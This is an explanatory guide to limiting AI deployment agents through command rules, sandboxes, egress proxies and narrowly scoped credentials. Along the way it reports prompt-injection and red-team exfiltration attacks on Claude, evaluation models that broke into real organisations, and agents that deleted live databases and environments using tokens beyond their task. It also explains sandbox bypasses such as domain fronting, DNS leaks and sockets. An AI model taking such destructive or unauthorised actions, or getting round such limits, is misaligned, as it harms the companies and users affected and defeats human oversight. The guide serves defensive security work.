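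Sometimes a command's text doesn't show whether it is safe to run. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, who work at Google, note in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (2026) that rolling back a program is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving a new configuration. The command is the same in both cases, so only a check of the system's state can tell them apart.

### Allowlists and lists of forbidden commands

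Saltzer and Schroeder's case for allowlists also applies to commands written in an unexpected form. If the model writes a forbidden command in a way that a denylist doesn't match, the command runs unless something else stops it. When an approved command doesn't match an allowlist, the harness refuses it or asks a person.

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how often lists of forbidden commands have gaps. They collected 1,709 lists from public projects, written for the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. A language model proposed other commands that might have the effect a list was meant to prevent, and the researchers ran each one in a sandbox to check. Across seven kinds of file operation, such as reading and deleting, between 69.0 and 98.6 per cent of the lists that targeted an operation missed at least one command that performs it. Closing the gap for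 file reading would take about 217 more entries on average. Chen and Lin found two likely causes: people who write the lists don't know the rarer commands, and they leave out commands with several uses to keep the harmless uses available.

The experiment covered file operations on one Linux system and no deployment programs, so the percentages may not apply to a list that forbids subcommands of `shipper`. There are far fewer ways to do what a single company program does than to read a file. But the agent can use its shell to run all the other programs on the machine, and some of them can start `shipper` or contact the deployment service directly.

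Long before AI agents existed, system administrators learned that blocking only a few commands is unreliable. The Unix program `sudo` lets a user run chosen commands with an administrator's authority. A version of its manual distributed by CentOS, a Linux project, warns that permitting "all but a few" commands rarely works as intended.

Allowlists are hard to use for a general coding agent, which may need hundreds of programs in a week and will interrupt its user for each new one. A deployment agent uses the same few commands each time, so its administrator can write the allowlist in an afternoon, and a request for any other command suggests that something has gone wrong. A short list of forbidden commands is still worth adding, because a deny rule holds even if someone later writes an overly broad allow rule.

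Claude Code, however, also runs some commands that aren't on the allowlist. Its built-in read-only commands, including those that print and search files, run without a prompt in every mode, and users can't edit the set. An administrator who doesn't want the deployment agent to print files has to write a deny or ask rule for each command that prints them. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar Codex setting that automatically runs only known-safe reads and requires approval for commands that can change something.

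### The Fuchsia profiles

Developers of Fuchsia, Google's operating system, can load published command lists into AI coding agents such as Gemini CLI and Claude. Fuchsia's *AI Coding Agent Tooling (fx agents)* describes seven lists, sorted by what the commands affect. They cover inspection, changes to local files, changes that other people will see, control of test devices, deletion of build caches, batch tools that act on many files, and commands that no agent may run. Four profiles combine the lists in different ways.

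| Profile | Runs without asking | Asks a person | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Inspection | Devices, cache deletion, batch tools | Local changes, external changes, never-allow list |
| Local changes (default) | Inspection, local changes, devices | External changes, cache deletion, batch tools | Never-allow list |
| External changes | Inspection, local changes, external changes, devices | Cache deletion, batch tools | Never-allow list |
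| Full access | Everything except the never-allow list | Nothing | Never-allow list |

Sorting commands by effect lets a developer decide once whether an agent should be able to publish anything, instead of judging 50 commands separately. It also puts approval prompts in sensible places. Under the default profile, an agent can commit a change on the developer's machine without approval but needs approval to push it to a shared server. The never-allow list, which includes commands that wipe uncommitted work, applies even under full access.

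Fuchsia also handles argument order in one dangerous case, the forced push, which can overwrite other people's work on a shared server. Several different options request a forced push, and the patterns look for them anywhere in a push command. The billing company's ask rule for live releases also needs to work regardless of argument order.

The grading depends on what a command normally does, though, and the names can mislead. The inspection list includes the commands that build and test the project. Both run code from the project, so an agent under the "read-only" profile can still change things if that code does. When a developer switches profiles, the software also keeps any rules they added by hand. An old permission to publish could therefore survive a switch to read-only, unless one of the new profile's deny rules also matches it.

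The main difficulty for a deployment agent is that the profiles are cumulative. Permission to change shared systems includes permission to edit, commit and rewrite local code, which suits a developer's assistant but gives a deployment agent power it should not have. The billing company could combine the lists differently, for example by allowing its agent inspection and a very short list of external changes but no local changes.

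### Replacing the shell with a purpose-built tool

A company can make its checks stricter than Claude Code's patterns by writing a hook, a script that the harness runs before each tool call and that can block it. For example, a hook could reject a command if the version number contains anything other than digits and dots. But the company would then be writing its own parser for shell commands, and it may be easier to remove the agent's access to the shell.

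In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the software security non-profit OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command, and to provide tools with more specific functions instead. In Claude Code, a rule that denies the whole shell tool removes it from the list of tools the model receives. A company can then allow individual tools by name.

Suppose the billing company builds a tool called `restart_service`. It takes two typed arguments, which accept only certain kinds of value. The service must be "billing" or "invoices", and the environment must be "test". However the model words its request, it can't use this tool to delete a service, add an option, chain a second command or restart anything in the live environment, because no argument accepts such a request. The tool's own code must check the values and refuse any others, because describing the permitted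 values to the model doesn't enforce them.

The types have to be narrow for this to work. If `restart_service` also accepted free text and inserted it into a shell command, the agent could use it to run arbitrary shell commands. A tool that runs any script in a given directory has the same problem.

Google uses tools of this kind to repair live services. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas walk through a simulated outage in which Gemini, Google's model, picks a tool called `borg_task_restart` instead of writing a script. Each tool has a label for its potential impact, such as "reversible" or "destructive". A separate policy layer then checks whether the action is allowed under current conditions, and an engineer confirms it. In the simulation, the engineer approves the restart, but it fails because the fault is in a recent configuration change. The typed tool limited the action to a restart but couldn't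 ensure that this was the right action.

Typed arguments also don't limit how often the agent calls the tool, or when. An agent stuck in a loop could restart the billing service every 30 seconds with valid arguments. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes the protections that Google requires behind such tools. Agents have rate limits, and each tool must offer a dry run that predicts the result before anything changes. The infrastructure should also prevent any single request from taking down production, whoever makes it. If an agent asks to drain a cell, which means directing traffic away from a group of machines, the control system first checks that the remaining machines have enough capacity.

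These checks should run somewhere the agent can't alter. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's tools to system calls, the fixed requests through which ordinary programs get an operating system to do privileged work. The operating system keeps its checks out of those programs' reach, but in all four agents the paper examined, the controls on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. The billing company should run `restart_service` as a separate program under its own account, so that a hijacked agent can call it but can't rewrite it.

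An agent's limits also depend on the credential its tool uses. Microsoft says its Azure SRE Agent needs a suitable role on a cloud service, such as Contributor, to restart or scale it. The Contributor role also allows the agent to delete the service. The tool offers only the restart, but a bug in its code or a leaked credential would expose the role's other permissions.

Removing the shell lowers an agent's performance. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same office tasks with different sets of tools. On 174 tasks in a simulated software company, agents with only a shell scored 21.8 to 24.5 percentage points higher than agents with only a catalogue of 60 typed tools. On 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, the advantage was 4.8 to 7.4 points. The shell-only agents were also cheaper to run, because an agent can combine several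 steps in one shell command. When the models could write small programs that called only the typed tools, they used fewer tokens but recovered little of the lost performance.

A deployment agent would probably lose less from being limited to a fixed catalogue of tools, though this is an inference, because Mak and colleagues didn't test an agent with such a narrow job. Their tasks were varied, and they had to guess in advance which 60 tools would cover a whole company's work, whereas a release repeats a few known operations. They recommend the shell where a company can isolate whatever the agent runs, and a fixed catalogue where security or compliance rules require one. But a deployment agent's job is to change systems outside its own machine, and isolating the shell does not limit what an authorised request does to those systems. That favours purpose-built tools for the release and the rollback,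 even if the agent keeps a restricted shell for reading logs and checking builds.

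## How are writable directories and network domains limited?

A sandbox limits where an approved build script can write and which hosts it can contact, whereas command rules don't cover what the script does once it runs.

### How the operating system refuses a write

Suppose someone adds a line to the billing project's build check that appends a command to `~/.bashrc`, a file the shell runs whenever a developer opens a terminal. The harness permits the check, and Claude Code starts a shell inside the sandbox. The shell starts the build program, which starts the script. The script has to make a system call to write to `~/.bashrc`, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, rejects the call with an error.

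On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own view of the file system, with most of the disk read-only. On macOS, it uses Seatbelt, a built-in framework that attaches a policy to the process. Codex uses the same two, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. On some Linux machines, it falls back on Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a program restrict its own access to files. Under all three, every process the command starts inherits the restriction, so the command can't escape it by launching another program.

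By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can write to the session's working directory, a temporary directory and any directory the user has added. If the billing company starts its deployment agent in the project's source directory, the agent's shell can therefore edit the source code, which a deployment agent should never do. To prevent this, the company can start the agent in a nearly empty directory or block writes to the source code.

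Some programs need to write to additional directories. Anthropic gives the example of `~/.kube`, where `kubectl` keeps its configuration. Allowing writes there grants much less access than running `kubectl` outside the sandbox, but it still carries some risk. The configuration determines which cluster of machines `kubectl` contacts and can specify a program for `kubectl` to run when signing in. A hijacked command could change both before the next release.

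### Reading needs its own limit

A write limit doesn't stop a program from reading. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets programs read credential files, including `~/.aws/credentials`, which holds keys for Amazon's cloud, and those in `~/.ssh`, which holds keys for signing in to other machines. The sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to block, so an administrator has to name each one.

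It is safer to block reads of the whole home directory and then reopen the project directory. Claude Code supports this because the rule with the narrower path applies when two read rules overlap. If the rule that reopens the project directory uses a single dot as its path, it has to be in the project's settings, where the dot stands for the project directory. In a user's settings, the dot stands for Claude Code's own configuration directory, so the sandbox hides the project and the build fails.

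### Protected files inside a writable directory

Some files in writable directories still need protection from the agent, because a program outside the sandbox will later run them or load settings from them. If the agent changes such a file, any harm occurs only when that program, which has full access, uses it.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from editing the agent's own settings, because otherwise a command could grant itself permissions or add a hook that runs outside the sandbox. The sandbox also protects shell startup files in the working directory and the hooks that git runs automatically, for example before a commit. Commands can't create the files that would make git treat the working directory itself as a repository, with a configuration chosen by an attacker. Allow rules can't lift these protections, so a user can remove them only by turning off file-system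 isolation altogether.

A file that doesn't exist yet is harder to protect than one that does. Anthropic also publishes the sandbox as a separate program, the sandbox runtime, which can enclose all of Claude Code. On macOS, the runtime checks each write against its protected paths. On Linux, it builds the list of protected paths once, at launch, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. The list therefore doesn't cover the hooks of a repository that the agent later downloads into the working directory.

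Zed protects all of git's data, not only the hooks and configuration, so its agent can't commit changes from inside the sandbox. This is inconvenient for a coding agent, but not for a deployment agent that releases only what others have committed.

No list of protected files can be complete, because much of a software project consists of instructions that other programs will run. In an example from Zed's *Sandboxing*, an agent edits a Makefile, a file of build instructions. The sandbox permits the edit, and the agent's addition runs with full access when a developer next builds the project in an ordinary terminal.

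A deployment agent that can write to the directory holding the finished build can change what runs on the company's servers without editing the source code or any hooks. The build, like the source, should therefore be read-only to the agent.

### One connection through the egress proxy

When the agent runs `shipper release billing 4.2 --env test` in Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, the command gets its own network namespace, a separate set of network connections with no link to the company's network. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections by default, except the one to the egress proxy. Claude Code runs the proxy on the same machine but outside the sandbox.

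Claude Code sets environment variables that contain the proxy's address. `shipper` reads them and sends the proxy a request to connect to the deployment service's host. The proxy compares the hostname with its lists of denied and allowed domains. If the host is allowed, the proxy looks up its IP address, opens a connection and relays the encrypted data in both directions without reading it.

If the build script tries to send the source code to a host that isn't on the list, Claude Code may hold the connection in an interactive session while it asks the user. If the administrator has turned on `strictAllowlist`, the proxy refuses the connection immediately. The script receives an error, and Claude Code adds the name of the blocked host to the output that the model reads.

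An unattended agent needs this setting or the equivalent lock in the company's managed settings. Without either, Claude Code lets commands contact unlisted hosts when it runs in the mode that skips permission prompts. In auto mode, unless one of these settings is on, the model can request extra hosts for a single command, and a classifier decides whether to grant them.

### What goes on the list

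Claude Code's list of allowed domains starts empty. If a user approves a host and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a lasting rule allowing that host. A rule that lets the agent's web-fetching tool open a site also lets shell commands reach it. A Codex profile starts with no network access. If an administrator turns networking on, the default is full access, and OpenAI advises also listing domains in most profiles.

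In both products, the wildcard `*.example.com` matches every subdomain of `example.com`. If the billing company used a wildcard for its own domain, the deployment agent could contact the wiki, the mail server and the customer database as well as the deployment service. An administrator should therefore write out the full hostname. In Claude Code, the entry should also include the port, because an entry without one allows every port on the host.

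### Traffic that a hostname check handles badly

Some programs, including plain `ssh` and most database drivers, ignore the proxy variables and try to connect directly. In Claude Code's sandbox, they fail even if the host is on the allowed list. This failure is safe, but it can lead administrators to weaken the sandbox. Anthropic suggests excluding the command from the sandbox, which gives it the user's full access to files and the network.

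Deployment tools are particularly likely to be excluded from the sandbox. Docker, which packages and runs software in containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Google's `gcloud` and the infrastructure program `terraform` may fail there on macOS when they check a server's certificate. If a company excludes `docker compose`, which starts programs listed in a project file, the agent can write that file and then run its contents with no sandbox. For programs that merely ignore the proxy variables, a transparent proxy is better than exclusion because it intercepts their connections at the network level. Anthropic recommends it as one option.

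Addresses on the agent's own machine need a separate check. Many cloud machines can reach a metadata service at 169.254.169.254, which may give credentials to any program that requests them. An attacker who controls an allowed hostname could point it there. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has therefore looked up each allowed hostname and refused the connection if the name leads only to local addresses. The check doesn't apply if the command gives a numerical address or if the traffic goes through a company's own proxy.

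Claude Code still connects to allowed hostnames on the company's private network, where a deployment service may well be. Codex blocks local and private addresses by default, so an administrator has to turn that block off to let it reach an internal deployment service by name, although the domain list still applies.

Because the traffic is encrypted, the proxy can check only the hostname that the program gives it. A malicious program can use domain fronting, which means naming an allowed host and then, inside the encrypted connection, requesting a different site hosted by the same provider. To detect this, a company needs a proxy that decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. The company must also install that proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs will accept the connection.

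Looking up a hostname can also send data out, because the name itself can contain data. Docker Sandboxes, which runs agents in small virtual machines, didn't apply its domain allowlist to these lookups, according to *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws.

### What an allowed domain permits

Even a proxy that checks every hostname correctly can let data out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, which runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. An outside researcher reported the flaw. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own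 service, which Cowork needs to work.

Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as granting access to every function the domain offers, whereas it used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It fixed the problem with a proxy that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests carrying the virtual machine's own token, so the attacker's key no longer works.

A code-hosting site such as GitHub poses the same problem on a larger scale, because anyone can open an account and receive files there. If the billing company allows access to GitHub so that its agent can fetch the latest code, a hijacked command could send the code to an attacker's repository. A proxy can enforce a narrower rule. In the web version of Claude Code, a dedicated proxy handles all git traffic, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). The proxy checks, for example,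 that the agent pushes only to the configured branch, then adds the real credential, which never enters the sandbox.

The list of allowed domains has to include the deployment service, through which the agent can do damage without sending data outside the company. The same host may accept a release, a rollback and a request to delete the deployed service, and a proxy that filters only by hostname would allow all three. The company could give the test and live systems separate hostnames and list only the test hostname, which would at least block live releases from the agent's shell. The agent's credential would still determine what the agent could delete within the test system.

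The company could also remove the deployment service from the shell's list of allowed domains. If the agent releases software through a purpose-built tool like `restart_service`, which runs outside the sandbox, its shell doesn't need network access to the service. A malicious build script then couldn't contact the service, whatever credential it found on the machine.

### Why each limit needs the other

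In a February 2026 test at Anthropic, a researcher on the company's internal attack team emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and persuaded them to run it. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions for Claude to read the user's Amazon credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude followed those instructions in 24 of 25 runs. The model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect because the instructions came from the user.

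The 25 runs show that a readable credential and an open network are enough for a theft. They don't show how often such attacks succeed in general, because they all used the same prompt. Blocking either reads of the credential file or connections to the outside address would have stopped the theft. A company should set both limits, because an administrator may forget a credential file and an attacker may find a way to send data through an allowed domain.

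Open file access can also defeat a network limit. Claude Code lets a user turn off file-system isolation but keep the domain list. A hijacked command could then add a line to the user's `~/.bashrc` that uploads the company's source code. The sandbox would block a direct upload, but when the user next opens a terminal, the line runs outside the sandbox, where the domain list doesn't apply.

Sandboxed commands can sometimes get around both the directory and network limits through Unix sockets, which look like files but connect one running program to another. For example, if an administrator lets sandboxed commands use Docker's socket, those commands can tell Docker to start a program with access to the whole machine. On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional filter to block these sockets, so an administrator should check that the filter is present.

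### How Codex arranges the rules

Claude Code keeps separate lists for permitted writes, blocked writes, blocked reads and exceptions to those blocks. Codex puts its file and network rules in a named profile and assigns each path `read`, `write` or `deny`. One profile can extend another, so the billing company could start from Codex's built-in read-only profile and add a single writable directory.

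| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping read rules | Narrower path wins | Narrower path wins |
| Overlapping write rules | Block wins | Narrower path wins |
| Two rules for the same path | Depends on the lists involved | `deny` beats `write`, which beats `read` |
| Overlapping domain rules | Block wins | Block wins |

The difference in write rules matters most when someone moves a policy from one product to the other. In Codex, an administrator can deny a whole directory and make one folder inside it writable. In Claude Code, the block would cover that folder too. For domains, neither product lets a narrower allow rule override a broader block, so an administrator can't block a domain with a wildcard and then allow one host within it.

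The Codex layout makes a strict read limit easy to describe. OpenAI publishes a sample profile that denies access to the whole disk, restores read access to the files that common tools need, and makes only the project writable. Codex can also deny files by pattern, such as every file ending in `.env`, where projects often keep passwords. On Linux, it searches for matching files before the sandbox starts, and an administrator may have to set how many folder levels deep it searches. A password file below that depth could remain readable.

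### What runs outside the boundary

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude's own tools for reading and editing files and for fetching web pages run outside it and are limited by permission rules. If an administrator blocks a credential file only in the sandbox settings, a shell command can't read it but Claude's file-reading tool still can. A permission rule that denies reading the file blocks both, because Claude Code also adds that rule to the sandbox.

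Hooks and local tool servers, which are separate programs that give the agent extra tools, run outside the shell sandbox with the user's full access. This is useful for a tool like `restart_service`, which needs a credential that the shell should not have, but an administrator who adds a tool server must trust its code. Anthropic therefore considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended work.

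The alternative is to put all of Claude Code inside a boundary, along with its file tools, hooks and local tool servers. The sandbox runtime does this without a container. Anthropic also describes a strict arrangement in which a container has no network connection, only a socket to a proxy on the host machine. Inside the container, the code can be read-only and the scratch space can exist only in memory, so it disappears when the container stops.

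A container shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw might let a program escape. gVisor, a layer that handles most system calls before they reach the host's kernel, makes this harder. A virtual machine goes further by running its own kernel. Firecracker, which runs very small virtual machines, can start one in less than 125 milliseconds, so using a fresh machine for each release is practical. But a virtual machine isn't automatically safer than gVisor, because its security depends on the software that runs it.

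A boundary around the whole agent must also permit whatever the agent itself needs. Claude Code has to contact the model's service and write to its own configuration directory. If the administrator keeps that directory between sessions, a hijacked session can leave a hook there that runs the next time someone starts Claude Code, perhaps outside the boundary. A deployment agent can avoid this by starting each release with a clean copy of the directory.

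Isolation can also hide an agent from the people responsible for monitoring it. Anthropic found that companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic offers event logs instead, but they arrive only after the fact. Across its products, the established isolation software held up but the proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed, so a small company should probably use an existing proxy and focus on the list of domains.

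### Testing the limits

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its tests of hacking ability had an unintended internet connection. Each test asked a Claude model to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the environments. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

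Anthropic's fuller report, published on 9 September 2026, covers four incidents in which models broke into real organisations' systems. In the one that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The earliest incident was in January, and the problem went unnoticed for about six months. The first two organisations Anthropic contacted hadn't detected the intrusions either.

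Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to the models, which discounted evidence that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. But it believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models were carrying out hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often a deployment agent would attack anyone. They do show that two companies with security expertise relied on a network limit that didn't exist.

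Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also advises them to tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no internet. If a model is wrongly told that there is no internet, it may mistake real systems for part of the exercise. The billing company should likewise tell its agent not to contact the live system, even if the company believes that the agent has no way to reach it.

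Sandboxes in coding agents can also fail quietly. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If it can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the administrator has set this to be an error. Zed may also run a command without a sandbox on Linux, with a warning in the output. Codex can ignore a new permission profile if any loaded configuration file contains an old sandbox setting.

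INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a record published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a bug in the strictest network setting of Anthropic's sandbox runtime. When the policy allowed no domains, the runtime didn't properly enforce the network limit, and sandboxed code could contact outside hosts. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16. An administrator who left the list of allowed domains empty to block everything would have had no reason to suspect a problem without trying a connection.

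A test of the sandbox's limits has to go through the agent's own shell, because a command that the user types directly into Claude Code usually runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a file in the home directory, which should fail, and declining any offer to retry outside the sandbox.

The billing company could extend this into a short script that the agent runs before its first release and after every update. The script would try to change the source code, read a credential file, contact an unlisted host and connect directly without the proxy. Every attempt should fail. The script should then check that the agent can still reach the test system, because a broken network connection would also make the network attempts fail.

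## Why do credentials decide how much a deployment agent can destroy?

On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent did this with one request, in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

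PocketOS was using Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the test environment, the agent found a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that Railway's API, the interface that takes requests from programs, would accept it for every other operation too. The agent used the token in a `curl` command to the API, which deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume held the live data, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same place.

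Written rules did not prevent the deletion. Cursor's standing instructions prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user requested them, and Crane reports that PocketOS's own project rules were similar. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This reply is weak evidence of the cause because the model wrote it after the event, though a wrong guess would fit what happened.

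### How much data PocketOS lost

In Crane's first account, the newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect vehicles from rental businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway then recovered the data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes Crane's announcement of the recovery on 27 April, three days after the deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes on Railway's behalf that PocketOS has all its data back.

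Some reports describe a worse outcome. Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the data from recent months. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) still described a restoration from the three-month-old backup on 4 May, but it also quotes a Railway employee who says the company restored the data. Both reports follow Crane's first account, which predates the recovery. Probably little or no data was permanently lost, though only Railway has stated that nothing is missing.

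Crane and Railway also disagree about the backups. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, writes that deleting a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway restored. Either way, PocketOS couldn't retrieve its recent data without help from Railway's staff.

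### What each limit would have done

Suppose PocketOS had limited the agent's commands, writable directories and network domains. The directory limit would not have stopped the request, because the request changed nothing on the agent's own machine. A command allowlist without `curl` would have blocked the agent from sending the request that way, but a permitted build script could still have sent it.

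The effect of a domain allowlist depends on the agent's job. A coding agent that never releases anything doesn't need Railway's API, so an administrator could leave that domain off the list. A deployment agent for PocketOS would have to contact Railway. Abdelwahab explains that the API treated the deletion like any request from a release script, so a proxy that checks only hostnames would have let it through.

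Blocking reads of the token file would have stopped the agent from using that token, but an administrator would have had to know that the file mattered, and Crane thought of the token as a minor one for managing domains. If the file was in the project directory, it would have stayed readable even under the stricter policy of blocking the home directory and then allowing reads of the project. Keeping tokens out of project files is safer.

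A narrower token would have limited the damage no matter how the agent found it. Crane complained that every Railway token had full power, but Abdelwahab lists several kinds. An account token covers everything the account can access, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project and can be limited to one environment. Apps that sign in on a user's behalf can receive more detailed permissions. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear.

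A token limited to the test environment could not have deleted a live volume. But this token was meant for managing the domains of PocketOS's services, presumably including the live ones, so even if it had been limited to one environment, that might well have been the live one. It also should have had no permission to delete. According to Abdelwahab's description, account, workspace and project tokens cover different resources but permit the same operations, so Crane's complaint was partly justified.

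### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported a similar case at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. In mid-December 2025, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that AI tools received the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that these engineers had not required the usual approval from a second person.

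Amazon acknowledges the outage but attributes it to a misconfigured role, "not AI". The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was involved, but only unnamed sources say that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

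The evidence for a wider pattern at Amazon is weaker. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon denies that this affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in the company. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents" before someone removed the reference. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI didn't cause it.

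Both accounts of the December outage include an engineer with too much access, so the lesson for credentials is the same whichever account is right. Amazon argues that any developer tool with that role could have caused the same problem. This is probably true, and it is a good reason to give an agent its own role instead of its user's.

### Credentials for one task

OpenAI's guide to agent security recommends combining limits on how long a credential works, which task it belongs to, which resource it covers and which operations it permits.

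In the billing release, the process would start when the developer asks for version 4.2 in the test environment. The company's identity system issues a task token recording the developer, the agent's runtime and the purpose. The harness exchanges this token for a second credential, which lasts perhaps ten minutes and only allows the billing service to be installed in the test environment. The deployment service checks these limits when the request arrives.

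The time limit mainly protects against forgotten tokens. If PocketOS's token had lasted an hour, it would almost certainly have expired before the agent found it. But an agent that needs only nine seconds to do damage can do a lot of it in an hour, and the attackers in the TanStack breach used a short-lived token while it was still valid. While a token is valid, the limits on resources and operations have to contain the harm. Tying the credential to a task stops a later session from reusing it and lets the company trace a release back to the person who asked for it.

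If a task turns out to need more access than its credential allows, OpenAI recommends that the agent pause and request a new grant. That way, the company using the agent doesn't have to issue a broad credential in advance.

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily end its access, because a token it has already passed to another service may remain valid. Revoking a token, in turn, doesn't stop work already under way. OpenAI therefore advises companies to be able to both stop an agent and revoke its tokens. Anthropic says that each session's virtual machine in Claude Cowork gets its own token with reduced permissions, which can be revoked without revoking the user's credential. Revoking a token can end a slow intrusion, but nobody could have revoked PocketOS's token in time.

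### Keeping the real credential out of the sandbox

Even a narrow credential is worth stealing while it is valid. Claude Code can hide a credential from sandboxed commands completely, but then `shipper`, the billing company's release program, can't sign in. Masking avoids this by giving `shipper` a placeholder, which the egress proxy replaces with the real token.

Suppose the token is in an environment variable called `SHIPPER_TOKEN`.

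1. An administrator marks the variable as masked and names the deployment service's host as the only place where the proxy may send the real value. The host must also be on the domain allowlist.
2. Claude Code creates a placeholder for the session. Sandboxed commands that read the variable get the placeholder.
3. `shipper` puts the placeholder in its request, where the token would normally go, and sends the request to the proxy.
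4. The proxy decrypts the request, finds the placeholder, checks the destination and inserts the real token.
5. The deployment service receives a valid token and installs version 4.2.

The real token never appears in `shipper` or its logs. If a malicious build script sends the variable to another allowed host, that host receives only the placeholder.

This protection works only if the administrator names the host. Otherwise, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token in requests to every allowed domain, so a script could send the real token to any of them by including the placeholder in a request.

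Masking also requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, a feature that Anthropic still labels experimental. Without decryption, the service receives the placeholder instead of the real credential, so the sign-in fails but the credential does not leak.

Masking a credential in a file is riskier. If the file also contains other settings, the administrator writes a pattern to pick out the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default lets sandboxed commands read the unmasked file, so an administrator should change that default to `deny`. On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file instead of masking it, so programs that need the file to sign in stop working in the sandbox.

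The program signs each request to Amazon's cloud with the secret key instead of including the key in the request. A signature made with a placeholder is invalid, so the proxy has to sign the request again with the real key. It can't do this for some requests, such as streaming uploads, and blocks those by default.

Masking stops a command from copying a credential, but any command in the sandbox can still use it, so masking alone might not have saved PocketOS's database. If Railway's host had been an approved destination for the token, the agent could have put the placeholder in the same `curl` command, and the proxy would have inserted the real token.

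### Handles that work once

Microsoft has a stricter design for Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. Mehta (2026), in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, explains that the sandbox can use credentials without holding them. Programs such as `git` and `kubectl` request a credential in the usual way but instead receive a handle, a string that works only at the egress proxy. Each handle works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation.

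For example, the agent might receive a handle for pushing a branch to one GitHub repository. If a script tries to use the handle to change that repository's settings or to access another repository, the proxy refuses. If the proxy allows a request, it adds a short-lived credential, which never enters the virtual machine or the text that the model reads.

With handles like these, PocketOS's agent could not have deleted a volume using permission to change a domain. But the proxy would have had to interpret the body of each request to Railway's API, because the agent's command named the delete operation there and not in the web address. A company that wants this protection has to write rules for each service its agent uses, which is more work than listing hostnames.

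According to Microsoft's product documentation, tokens for individual tool calls work once, while the agent's identity tokens last about an hour. The documentation is less clear about what handles the tokens. In one passage, the proxy attaches them so that tool code never handles them. In another, a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool process, where a malicious program might be able to read it.

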